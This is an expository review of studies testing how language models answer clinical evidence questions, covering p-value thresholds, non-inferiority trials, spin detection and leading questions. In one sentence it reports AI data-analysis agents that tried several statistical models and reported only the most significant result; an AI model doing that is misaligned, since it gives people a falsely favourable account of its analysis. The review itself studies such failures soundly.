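Most of the models in MedEvidence date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-5 was only 2 to 6% more accurate than the much older GPT-4o-mini on questions from systematic reviews. Both models were weaker at classifying the quality of the evidence.

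Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set a harder task. Eight models and research agents had to find the evidence on the open web and write a full conclusion, while a filter blocked the Cochrane reviews. The researchers broke each conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review. The F1 score is high only if the review supports most of the model's facts and the model covers most of the reviewers' facts. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 out of 1.

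Consumer products such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, scored between 0.361 and 0.522, although they could look up the reviews. Jung and colleagues found that the products' conclusions were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the reviews.

A system can get a low F1 score without recommending the wrong treatment, because it can lose points for leaving out a detail or adding a true statement that the review does not contain. A model would also lose points for writing "no difference" where the reviewers were uncertain, but the overall score does not distinguish that error from a missing detail. The scoring is also uncertain, since two medical experts agreed only 69% of the time on whether the review supported, contradicted or did not mention a model's statement.

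## Answers on either side of p = 0.05

On MedEvidence, models often answered "no difference" where Cochrane's reviewers considered the effect uncertain. The models had to read whole studies to answer those questions, so the error could have many causes. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) isolated one of them in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. "Dichotomania" is the habit of sorting results into significant and nonsignificant and treating the second group as showing no effect. They described a trial in a few sentences, varied only the p-value and recorded whether a model's answer changed. Many models recommended the drug with the higher recovery rate when p was 0.049 and said there was no difference when it was 0.051.

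### Describing, predicting and advising

In the trial behind two of the three questions, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The prediction question asks whether a person from the same population is more, less or equally likely to recover on Drug A, or whether this cannot be determined. The advice question asks which drug the model would advise doctors to prescribe, and the possible answers are Drug A, Drug B, or no difference between them. Both questions tell the model to assume there are no earlier studies.

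The description question uses another invented trial, in which terminal cancer patients wrote daily about either their blessings or other people's misfortunes. The first group lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and the second 7.5. The model only has to identify which group lived longer on average, so the p-value is irrelevant.

In August and September 2024, McShane and colleagues put these questions to 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 100 times for each of ten p-values. They later added o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The table shows how many times out of 100 some of the models chose Drug A.

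| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.049 | Advice, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

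Advice from Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini changed almost completely at the 0.05 threshold. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku recommended Drug A every time. GPT-4o's advice changed mainly at 0.10, the other common threshold, where its recommendations of Drug A fell from 92 to 36 as p rose from 0.099 to 0.101. Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study, gave the steadiest answers.

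Human researchers had made mistakes on the same questions. In earlier studies by McShane and Gal, academics were much more likely to choose Drug A when the p-value was below 0.05, though this effect was smaller when they had to give advice than when they had to predict.

### The answers on offer

The advice question is seriously limited because it has no option for "the evidence does not settle it". At p = 0.051, the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 16 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. Even a model that interpreted the result correctly had to either recommend Drug A or report a false equivalence.

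The prediction question, unlike the advice question, offers "cannot be determined" as an answer, and the models used it. The 12 original models answered the prediction question about 36,000 times across all prompts and p-values. McShane and colleagues report only 180 answers of "equally likely", 168 of them from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Most of the models that advised "no difference" therefore answered "cannot be determined" when they could. The advice results show that a small change in p can reverse a recommendation, but they probably exaggerate how often a model would tell a patient that the drugs are equal if it could answer in its own words.

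The description question gives better evidence that models report sameness where there is a difference, because some chose "no different" even though "cannot be determined" was available. In one version, the answer options did not say that they referred only to the people in the study. Claude 3 Sonnet chose "no different" in 1,566 of its 3,000 answers to this version, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 770 and GPT-4 Turbo in 588, even though the question included two different averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 100 correct answers at p = 0.049 to none at p = 0.051, but its wrong answers seem to have been "cannot be determined".

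Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly every time when each option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". It may have interpreted the shorter version as a question about whether the writing exercise worked. That would make its cautious answers more reasonable, but not the sudden change at p = 0.05.

### Quoting the statisticians' principles

McShane and colleagues expected a warning to help, so they added to the prompt either all six of the American Statistical Association's 2016 principles on p-values or only the third. The third principle is that nobody should draw a conclusion or make a decision just because a p-value falls on one side of a cut-off.

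The advice barely changed. At p = 0.051, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended Drug A 7 times without the principles, 6 times with all six and 4 times with only the third. o3-mini recommended it 18, 23 and 19 times, respectively.

On the prediction question, several models' answers changed more sharply at the 0.05 threshold when the prompt included the principles. Without them, Claude 3 Haiku chose Drug A 100 times at both p = 0.049 and p = 0.051. With all six, it still chose Drug A 100 times at 0.049 but never at 0.051. GPT-4o Mini's count of Drug A choices at p = 0.051 fell from 99 to 10. McShane and colleagues suggest that any mention of p-values and thresholds may lead a model to give them more weight.

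Some of the change may instead come from the models following the principles in the prompt. Another principle is that a p-value by itself is not a good measure of evidence, which could make a model less likely to predict anything from one trial. With the third principle in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose Drug A at any of the reported p-values, even 0.01. Its answers were too cautious, but they were no longer dichotomous. This explanation does not work for Claude 3 Haiku, whose answers became cautious only above 0.05.

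The principles did help o3-mini with some questions. The third principle raised its correct answers to the shorter description question from 16 to 87 at p = 0.099, and its predictions of Drug A from 0 to 37 at p = 0.051.

### How little changes at the threshold

McShane and colleagues argue that Drug A is the right answer at every p-value they used. They start from a flat prior, which treats every possible difference between the drugs as equally plausible before the trial. After the trial, the true difference has a normal distribution centred on the observed 8 points, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. The area under the curve below zero, where Drug B is better, equals one of the two tails that make up the p-value, so the probability that Drug A is better is 1 − p/2.

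At p = 0.049 this probability is 0.9755, and at p = 0.051 it is 0.9745. Even at p = 0.26, the highest value in the experiment, it is 0.87. The confidence intervals are nearly identical too:

- p = 0.049: +0.04 to +15.96 points
- p = 0.051: −0.03 to +16.03 points

With these recovery rates, a trial with about 300 patients per group would give the first result and one with about 295 would give the second. Losing five patients from each group should not turn a recommendation into a claim that the drugs are the same. Stang and Rothman (2024), in *Authors’ Reply*, quote an editorial that mentions almost the same case and says researchers are free to treat 0.051 and 0.049 as "not being categorically different".

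The formula gives the probability that Drug A is better by any amount, however small. If only a difference of more than 5 points matters, a flat prior gives a probability of about 77% that Drug A is better by more than 5 points and about 23% that the difference is within 5 points. These probabilities are almost the same on either side of p = 0.05, and "no difference" is the less likely conclusion in both cases.

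Every classification has a boundary. Under the definitions used for trials A to E, an interval from −0.03 to +16.03 is inconclusive, while one from +0.04 to +15.96 shows that Drug A is better. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks how anyone could call a result inconclusive without some threshold. She has a point, and if a summary can use only one label, a trivial difference in the data will sometimes change it. But crossing the boundary should change the label from "better" to "inconclusive", not to "the same". If the summary also gave the interval, readers could see that the two results are almost identical.

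### Evidence on later models

The 12 original models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025. Nobody seems to have published the same test on later models. McShane speculates in Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) that newer models may be more dichotomous because they imitate people better. The evidence for this is weak because it comes mainly from o3-mini, a small model.

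Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 results from biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. In one of the three fields, each result came with an effect size and an adjusted p-value. Both models usually gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. The study did not vary the p-value around 0.05. In the field with p-values, it also counted a hypothesis as true only if its own adjusted p-value was below 0.05, so a model would need to consider the threshold to score well.

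*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) documents the opposite error. AI agents analysing data sometimes reported a relationship when the data contained no real one. In some cases they misread high p-values as strong evidence, and in others they tried several statistical models and relied on the most significant result.

### The case for ignoring significance

Whether a model should recommend Drug A at p = 0.051 depends on how evidence should guide decisions, which has long been disputed. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that statistical significance should not determine which treatment a health system adopts. Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, summarise his rule as adopting the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, which is the value of the expected health gain minus the added cost.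 Under this rule, uncertainty should influence whether to pay for more research, but not which treatment to use in the meantime.

*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post about Claxton's paper, explains the reasoning. Patients need treatment now, so someone has to choose one of the treatments without delay. Wrongly keeping the old treatment does as much harm as wrongly adopting the new one, so it does not matter which is current practice.

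Dakin and Wordsworth apply Claxton's rule to a Scottish trial for couples with unexplained infertility. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than no treatment, with a p-value of 0.09, and cost £5,604 per additional birth. In surveys, people value an additional birth at £10,000 or more, so the rule favours insemination. An analyst who took the nonsignificant result to mean no difference would have compared only the costs and recommended no treatment.

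In *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, Gelman (2024), a statistician who has argued alongside McShane for abandoning statistical significance, shows what someone who changes their choice at a p-value threshold would have to believe. If wrongly choosing Drug A causes a loss of L₁, wrongly choosing Drug B causes a loss of L₂, and neither loss depends on the size of the difference between the drugs, then Drug A is the better choice whenever the probability that it is superior exceeds L₁ / (L₁ + L₂). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. With a flat prior, p = 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.975 that Drug A is superior. A model that stops recommending Drug A at that point therefore acts as if wrongly choosing it were 39 times as bad as wrongly choosing Drug B (0.975 / 0.025), though nothing in the question suggests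 such an imbalance.

### Reasons to hesitate before choosing Drug A

A flat prior is unrealistic because it treats enormous differences between drugs as no less plausible than small ones. In *How large should the next study be?* (2022), van Zwet and Goodman built a more realistic prior from 45,955 results in Cochrane reviews. The table shows the probability that the treatment with the better result in a trial is truly better.

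| p-value | Flat prior | Prior from Cochrane reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 69% |

The realistic prior lowers confidence in Drug A, but Drug A is still more likely to be the better drug in every row. Only evidence about these particular drugs, such as earlier trials that favoured Drug B, could reverse the preference, and the question rules out such evidence.

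Prior evidence also reduces the expected size of the benefit. Suppose true differences between drugs for this disease vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. The formula Gelman uses divides the observed difference by 1 + (SE/4)² to get the expected advantage of Drug A. The standard error (SE) is about 4.1 points, so the observed 8 points shrink to about 3.9. The expected advantage falls only from 3.94 to 3.90 points when p rises from 0.049 to 0.051.

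An advantage of 3.9 points might not be worth the side effects or the price. If a patient considers Drug A's side effects as bad as a 3-point drop in the chance of recovery, Drug A is still the better choice. If the patient considers them as bad as a 6-point drop, Drug B is better even at p = 0.01, where Drug A's expected advantage is about 5 points. Claxton's rule already takes costs and harms into account, but the advice question mentions neither, which weakens the claim that Drug A is the correct answer to it. Recommending Drug A relies on the assumption that the drugs are otherwise alike.

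The need to control errors is a more direct challenge to Claxton. If a new drug and an old one are equally effective, the new one will do better by luck in about half of all trials. A regulator that approved whichever drug scored higher would give companies a reason to run many small trials and submit the luckiest. If the regulator instead requires an advantage that is significant at the 0.05 level, an equally effective new drug will pass in only 2.5% of trials. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more treatments that work. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* (Habibzadeh, 2024) applied different thresholds to 22,500 trials and found 28.5% significant at 0.05 but only 14.2% at 0.005.

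Gelman concedes that significance testing gives researchers a common standard, whereas a full decision analysis gives them many more choices, and so more chances to make mistakes or cheat. These are good reasons for regulators and journals to set a threshold in advance, but they matter less to a patient who has to take one of two approved drugs.

Doctors can also have good reasons to favour an established treatment. They may have prescribed it to millions of people, while a trial like the one in the question would have given the new drug to only about 300. If none of those 300 had a given serious side effect, it could still affect up to about 1% of patients. Switching also costs money, as does switching back if a later trial favours the old drug. The question does not specify which drug is established, so these reasons do not support a model's preference for Drug B.

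Dakin and Wordsworth accept some of these limits. In a trial of a steroid nasal spray for 217 children with glue ear, the spray appeared to cost £347 for each additional child cured. But they were at most 65% certain that it increased the chance of a cure, and the children who received it did slightly worse on another measure of health. They suggest that a health system might reasonably offer such a treatment only as part of further research.

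### Which drug is better supported, and which to take

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate what the evidence shows from which drug to take. If a patient asks which drug the evidence shows to be better, the faithful answer at p = 0.051 is that the trial favours Drug A but is not conclusive. If the patient asks which one to take, and the drugs cost the same and have similar side effects, "Drug A" is a sound answer. The model reports a false difference only if it adds that the trial has shown Drug A to be more effective. If a larger trial clearly showed that Drug A works better, but Drug A had worse side effects, a particular patient could still have good reason to take Drug B.

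At p = 0.051, GPT-4 predicted in only 1 of 100 attempts that patients would do better on Drug A, yet it recommended Drug A in all 100. Someone who judged the evidence separately from the decision could consistently give both answers. But GPT-4 was also certain of the prediction at p = 0.049, and such a person would not have been.

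## Judging whether a trial met its primary outcome, including non-inferiority trials

To report a trial's result, a model must first determine whether the trial met its primary outcome. In a superiority trial, this usually means identifying that outcome and checking whether the difference was significant. Non-inferiority trials are harder because a nonsignificant difference can be either a success or a failure, depending on the margin. Recent models judge cancer trials correctly about 97% of the time when they can read the abstract. But the abstract usually states the conclusion, so these scores do not show that a model could reach it by comparing the confidence interval with the margin.

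### Where the margin comes from

In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to choose a margin. The margin can be no larger than M1, the lower end of the 95% interval for the old drug's advantage over placebo in past trials. Researchers then choose a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept.

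The FDA's example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, which the INJECT trial compared with the older drug streptokinase. In earlier trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. A new drug had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. INJECT ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

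Requiring a new drug to keep half of the old drug's benefit is partly a practical choice, because a narrower margin often makes a heart trial too large to run. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is wary of relying on a fraction alone. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comments until May 2026, points out that if the old drug has a large effect, patients may not accept losing a large part of it.

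Because of how researchers choose the margin, a successful non-inferiority trial doesn't prove that a new drug is as effective as the old one. The FDA says its method shows only that the new drug is effective. A model that summarises such a trial as "the two drugs work equally well" may therefore be reporting a false equivalence.

The result also depends on the old drug having worked in the trial. If neither drug worked, the two groups would still do about equally well. The FDA lists depression among the conditions for which even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo. Similar response rates for two antidepressants in a trial without a placebo group are therefore weaker evidence that both drugs work than they appear to be.

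### Which end of the interval counts

Non-inferiority depends on the end of the confidence interval where the new treatment looks worst. The FDA subtracts the new drug's success rate from the old drug's, so the upper end has to be below the margin. The EMA subtracts the old drug's rate from the new drug's, so the lower end has to be above minus the margin. If the trial counts deaths instead of cures, the opposite end matters in each case. A reader therefore has to know which treatment is new, whether the outcome is good or bad, and the order of subtraction.

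Both agencies normally use a two-sided 95% interval. With that interval, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of being found non-inferior. The EMA's draft also uses the 95% interval for equivalence, instead of the more lenient 90% interval.

A non-inferiority test compares the confidence interval with the margin, not with zero. If the margin is 10 points and the interval for the difference (new drug minus old) runs from −9 to −1, the new drug is non-inferior and also worse than the old one.

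### Patients who stop or switch treatment

An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they never took the treatment. This is the usual choice in superiority trials, where patients who stop or switch treatment tend to make the groups' results look more alike, so a benefit is harder to show. In a non-inferiority trial, the same tendency makes non-inferiority easier to show.

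Suppose a new drug cures 70% of the patients who take it and the old drug cures 80%. If 30% of each group switch to a third drug that works equally well in both groups, the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 7. A large enough trial with a margin of 8 points would then find the new drug non-inferior.

A per-protocol analysis leaves out patients with major departures from the trial plan, such as those who stopped taking the drug. It can also mislead. If patients stop taking the new drug because it isn't helping them, leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is.

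The traditional advice is to do both analyses and claim non-inferiority only if they agree. Newer guidance moves away from this. In its draft guidance, the EMA advises against using per-protocol analyses by default. ICH, which sets international standards for drug trials, warns in guidance quoted by Lynggaard (2024) that a per-protocol analysis may not match any relevant definition of the treatment effect. Both bodies want researchers to decide in advance which effect they are estimating, including how to handle the results of patients who stop or switch treatment. For example, the EMA says researchers should not ignore a patient's switch from one of the compared treatments to the other.

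### Claiming superiority afterwards

If the whole confidence interval favours the new treatment, the treatment is superior as well as non-inferior. The FDA allows researchers to test for superiority after non-inferiority without a stricter threshold, provided the trial has one primary outcome and one dose of the new drug. A drug that is only as effective as its comparator has just a 2.5% chance of passing the superiority test, because passing the easier test does not improve its chances. The EMA's draft requires researchers to plan the second test in advance.

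Switching from superiority to non-inferiority after a trial has failed is rarely acceptable, because the researchers would have to choose a margin after seeing the data. They may also have taken less care to keep patients on their assigned treatment, since lapses would tend to make a false claim of superiority less likely.

### A trial with two answers

The French MONOI trial illustrates these steps. Its results are included in a 2013 review by Hernandez, Pasupuleti and colleagues, *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients*. The trial tested whether patients on three-drug HIV treatment could stop two of the drugs and continue with darunavir, boosted by a small dose of ritonavir. It assigned 112 patients to stop the two drugs and 113 to keep taking all three. The primary outcome was treatment success, meaning a low level of virus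 in the blood by week 48.

| Analysis | Success after stopping two drugs | Success on all three | Difference in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-protocol | 94% | 99% | −4.9 (−9.1 to −0.8) |
| Intention-to-treat | 87.5% | 92% | −4.5 (−11.2 to +2.1) |

A higher success rate is better, and the table subtracts the old treatment's rate from the new one's, so the lower end of the interval determines whether the new treatment is non-inferior. Hernandez and colleagues report that the trial established non-inferiority in the per-protocol analysis but not in the other analysis. The margin must therefore have been between 9.1 and 11.2 points. Among the reviewed trials of previously treated patients, the only margin in that range was 10 points.

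Intention-to-treat was the stricter analysis here, contrary to the usual expectation. The two estimates are almost the same, but the intention-to-treat interval is much wider, mainly because the per-protocol success rates are close to 100%, where rates vary less by chance. The per-protocol interval lies entirely below zero, so in that analysis the simpler treatment was worse but still non-inferior.

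Converting the results to 95% intervals gives about −9.8 to 0.0 for the per-protocol analysis and −12.5 to +3.4 for intention-to-treat. The verdicts stay the same, though the lower limit of the per-protocol interval is now very close to the margin. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the investigators were right that they could not conclude non-inferiority. A faithful summary for a patient would be that stopping two of the drugs may work slightly less well, and that the trial did not rule out a loss large enough to matter.

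### How authors report failed non-inferiority trials

Hernandez and colleagues reviewed 42 HIV trials of 21,919 patients, published up to 2011. They judged the trials against the 2006 extension of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced a revised version of this extension, with examples and explanations.

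All 42 trials had a margin set in advance, and about two thirds used one between 10 and 12 points. Only 12 trials (29%) included a justification for the margin. The main conclusion relied on both types of analysis in 5 trials and on intention-to-treat analysis alone in 31.

The reviewers found spin in 11 of the 16 trials in which non-inferiority was inconclusive or not established. In 6, they judged that the authors had claimed or emphasised non-inferiority anyway.

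This count of false claims is probably too high. The review's table of results lists 25 trials that established non-inferiority and five others in which the new treatment was superior. That leaves only 12 that could have failed, so at least four of the 16 "failed" trials must be ones in which the new treatment was superior. A superior treatment is also non-inferior, so a claim of non-inferiority in those trials is true. The reviewers mention three such trials whose authors made that claim. If these are among the six trials counted as making false claims, at most three of the claims were false.

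Another of the 16 shows why "inconclusive" can be a misleading summary. The DART trial, in Uganda and Zimbabwe, tested whether doctors could monitor HIV treatment without routine laboratory results. Of the patients monitored this way, 28% died or developed a new severe HIV-related illness, compared with 21% of those who also had laboratory monitoring. The hazard ratio was 1.31 (interval 1.14 to 1.51), and the margin was 1.18. The whole interval is above 1, so patients without laboratory monitoring did worse, but the reviewers called the trial inconclusive because the interval includes the margin.

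*Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) gives a firmer figure for cancer. Of 52 reports published from 2010 to 2019 on trials that had failed to show non-inferiority, 39 contained spin (75%, interval 62% to 85%). Most of it was mild. In the abstracts' conclusions, 24 reports had low spin, which usually meant that the authors admitted the failure, and 8 had high spin.

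In six of those conclusions, the authors promoted the new treatment on safety alone. A patient may reasonably accept a less effective drug to avoid side effects, but needs to know that the trial did not rule out a large loss of benefit.

### How well models judged 250 cancer trials

Windisch's study of spin in cancer trials, described earlier, also tested how much text a model needs to judge correctly whether a trial met its primary outcome. The researchers took 250 trials from seven leading journals, each with two groups and one primary outcome. Two researchers judged each trial independently, and agreed on 97% before discussing the rest. They classed 146 trials as positive and 104 as negative. Three OpenAI models then judged the same trials from different parts of the abstract.

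| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Methods and conclusion | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Methods, results and conclusion | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Title and full abstract | 90% | 93% | 97% |

A model that always answered "positive" would have been right 58% of the time. Not every model leaned towards reporting success. GPT-4o's scores when it read the methods, results and conclusion imply that it misclassified about 15 successful trials as failures and only about one failed trial as a success.

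### Using disagreement to flag spin

The researchers flagged a trial for possible spin if o1 classified it as positive from the conclusion alone but negative from the title and full abstract, which happened with 10 trials. Besides the six conclusions that left out the primary outcome, one reported an improvement only in a subgroup, and another mixed better secondary results with the unimproved primary one without distinguishing them.

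For comparison, one of the researchers examined 10 randomly chosen trials that o1 had correctly judged negative from the conclusion. Only one of these conclusions left out the primary result for all patients and reported a favourable subgroup instead. The flag therefore seems to identify conclusions that hide a failure, though the samples are tiny.

This method probably misses most spin. It flagged 10 of the 104 negative trials, while human coders usually find spin in half or more of such trials. A conclusion can exaggerate a benefit and still admit that the trial failed, in which case o1 would give the same answer both times. The method might also work less well with better models. A better model might guess that a trial failed because the conclusion leaves out the primary outcome. Its two answers would then agree and the trial would not be flagged, even though the conclusion would be just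 as misleading to a human reader.

### Non-inferiority trials among the 250

The remaining two flagged trials were non-inferiority trials with clear conclusions. One compared whole-body radiation with chemotherapy as preparation for a transplant in children with leukaemia. The other compared ibandronic acid tablets with zoledronic acid, given into a vein, for breast cancer that had spread to the bones. In both, the authors wrote that one treatment was better without saying it was the old one. Windisch suggests that o1 treated the better treatment as the new one and so classified the trial as positive.

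This mistake would not have misled a patient who asked which treatment did better. With the full abstract, o1 classified both trials correctly. The study allowed non-inferiority trials but gives no separate score for them, so we don't know how well the models handled them overall.

A model could score perfectly and still explain such trials incorrectly, because the labels "positive" and "negative" each cover results that require different answers. The table applies these labels to four trials from the HIV review and gives the percentages of patients whose treatment kept the virus at a low level.

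| New treatment and comparator | New | Old | Difference (95% interval) | Label | What the trial supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenofovir and emtricitabine, against zidovudine and lamivudine | 84% | 73% | +11 (+4 to +19) | Positive | The new treatment is better |
| Atazanavir, against lopinavir | 78% | 76% | +1.7 (−3.8 to +7.1) | Positive | The new treatment is not worse by more than the margin |
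| Tenofovir, against stavudine | 80% | 84% | −4 (−10.4 to +1.5) | Negative | Inconclusive |
| Raltegravir once a day, against twice a day | 83% | 89% | −5.7 (−10.7 to −0.8) | Negative | The new schedule is worse |

A model would wrongly report a difference for atazanavir if it took "positive" to mean "better". It would also wrongly report equivalence for tenofovir against stavudine and for the raltegravir schedules if it took "negative" to mean "no difference".

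A model could also label all four trials correctly without using the margin, by finding the sentence in which the authors say whether they established non-inferiority. If that sentence were missing or wrong, the model would have to compare the interval with the margin itself. Neither Windisch nor the studies by Yun, Polzak, McShane and their colleagues tested this skill. The nearest evidence is a single answer in Polzak's benchmark, where DeepSeek V3 cited the non-inferiority of daily coronavirus testing as a reason to answer "no difference". The FDA warns against this confusion, but one answer cannot show how common it is.

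### Abstracts with reversed results

A model might classify a published trial correctly because it memorized the result during training. To check for this, Windisch's later study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 250 trials, with parts of the text missing or altered.

When the models saw only a trial's title, they were right 79 to 88% of the time. Some titles reveal the result, but the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles when they reversed the findings, so the models probably also recognised some trials or used other clues. When the models saw only a trial's DOI, the code that identifies a published article, they were right 63 to 67% of the time, slightly better than always answering "positive".

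The researchers then reversed the primary result in every abstract, changing as little else as possible. The models followed the altered text in 96 to 99% of cases. Adding the original DOI, which might have prompted recall of the real result, left GPT-5.2 at 99% but lowered Gemini from 98% to 97% and Claude from 96% to 95%. Recall of the original trial therefore had little influence when the abstract stated a clear result.

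Claude's few errors were mostly on failed trials that the researchers had rewritten as successes. It followed the rewritten result in 92% of these, compared with 99% of successes rewritten as failures. A model biased towards reporting benefits would show the opposite pattern. However, the rewritten abstracts may have kept other signs of failure, such as disappointing secondary results.

A model asked what an abstract reports should follow the text. But the researchers edited both the results and the conclusion of every abstract, so the two still agreed. In an abstract with spin, the results and conclusion often disagree, and a model that follows consistent text almost perfectly could still rely on the wrong sentence.

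### Detecting switched outcomes

Authors can also make a failed trial look successful by replacing the primary outcome with a more favourable one, which is called outcome switching. Detecting it requires comparing the planned outcome with the reported one. Ajdovec and colleagues gave their small language models this task, using pairs of outcomes from published trials.

The comparison can require medical knowledge. A human annotator labelled "log HbA1c" and "glycaemic control" as a match, because HbA1c is a measure of blood sugar. "Blood pressure" and "systolic BP" did not count as a match, because systolic pressure is only one of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. If they did count, authors who planned to report both numbers could report only the better one.

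The researchers used 300 pairs to develop their prompts and settings and tested the models on another 2,496. Early errors included failing to recognise medical abbreviations, misinterpreting long descriptions and accepting outcomes that the authors had reported only in part. The researchers added an instruction to reject partial matches, which improved some models but made Llama 3 8B far too strict, reducing the share of true matches it recognised from 58% to 33%.

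A majority vote among three models gave the best result. It found 79% of all true matches (recall), and 76% of the pairs it labelled as matches were correct (precision). The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.78. Earlier researchers had reported 0.87 to 0.90 with versions of BERT, an older type of language model, that they had trained specifically for this task. The comparison is not quite fair, because their data still contained duplicate pairs, which can make a test easier.

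These figures imply that the vote wrongly accepted about 7% of mismatched pairs and rejected about 21% of true matches. If used to detect outcome switching, it would therefore miss few mismatches but raise many false alarms. A mismatch also does not prove switching, since a trial can properly report many secondary outcomes alongside its primary one. A complete system would have to find the outcomes in the article, then check whether the authors reported the primary one anywhere and presented it as primary.

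The models could also generate explanations for their decisions. The researchers judged more than half of these valuable, but about one in ten contained invented information. The researchers suggest testing larger models next.

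## Asking which treatment is best

Patients ask chatbots which treatment is best, and the wording implies that one of them is. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the word "best" on a model's answer when the treatments are equivalent. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other leading questions and on choices between equal options, most of them outside medicine.

### What the question takes for granted

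If two antidepressants are equivalent, answering "Which is best?" faithfully requires correcting the assumption that one is better. "How do they compare?" can be answered "about the same". "Is the new drug better than the old one?" can be answered "no", but that could mean that the old drug is better, that the drugs are equivalent or that the trials were inconclusive. A patient who hears only "no" after an inconclusive trial may conclude that the drugs are equivalent.

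Which treatment is best also depends on the criterion, since one drug might have the highest response rate and another the fewest side effects. *Introducing the treatment hierarchy question in network meta-analysis* (2020) recommends that researchers who rank treatments state their criterion in advance. Patients who ask a chatbot rarely state a criterion, so the model has to choose one.

A narrow question can also lead a model to make a recommendation it would not otherwise make. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models 19 descriptions of people's mental health, including one person under ordinary stress who probably needed no treatment. The models suggested the meditation app Headspace in 6.5% of responses when asked what they would recommend, and in 84% when asked whether there were any apps they would recommend, although they could have answered "no".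 Models that rated the options for the person under ordinary stress gave Headspace +2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, but they rated doing nothing higher. Asking "Which app is best?" would leave even less room to recommend doing nothing.

### Positive and negative versions of one question

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether the wording of a medical question changes a model's conclusion when the evidence stays the same. They took 368 Cochrane reviews, averaging nearly five trials each, and wrote pairs of questions that leaned in opposite directions, such as "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?"

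Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 6,614 such pairs, with the same trial abstracts provided for both questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it implied that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Because models can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers also asked each positive question twice. The table shows how often the two conclusions matched.

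| Type of question | Positive question asked twice | Positive and negative versions |
|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Technical, single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Technical, four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| Plain-language questions | 75.5% | 71.9% |

Opposite wording therefore lowered agreement by about 4 percentage points overall and by nearly 8 in conversations. The gap usually widened as a conversation went on, but by the later turns the two versions differed in much more than one word. In the positive version, the user mentioned a friend's success and good reviews online, asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe, and finally thanked the model for recommending it. The larger gap could come from the added pressure, the length of the conversation or both.

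Nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question was identical, so most of the inconsistency did not come from the wording. Not every disagreement was a contradiction, because "same" and "uncertain" counted as different conclusions. The researchers did not systematically check Gemini's judgements against human ones. Random mistakes by Gemini would have lowered both columns, so they could not explain the gap, but Gemini might have misread answers to negative questions more often.

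None of the study's questions compared two treatments or used the word "best". The study shows that a leading question can change how a model interprets the evidence, but it doesn't show how often a leading question would cause a model to report a difference between equivalent treatments.

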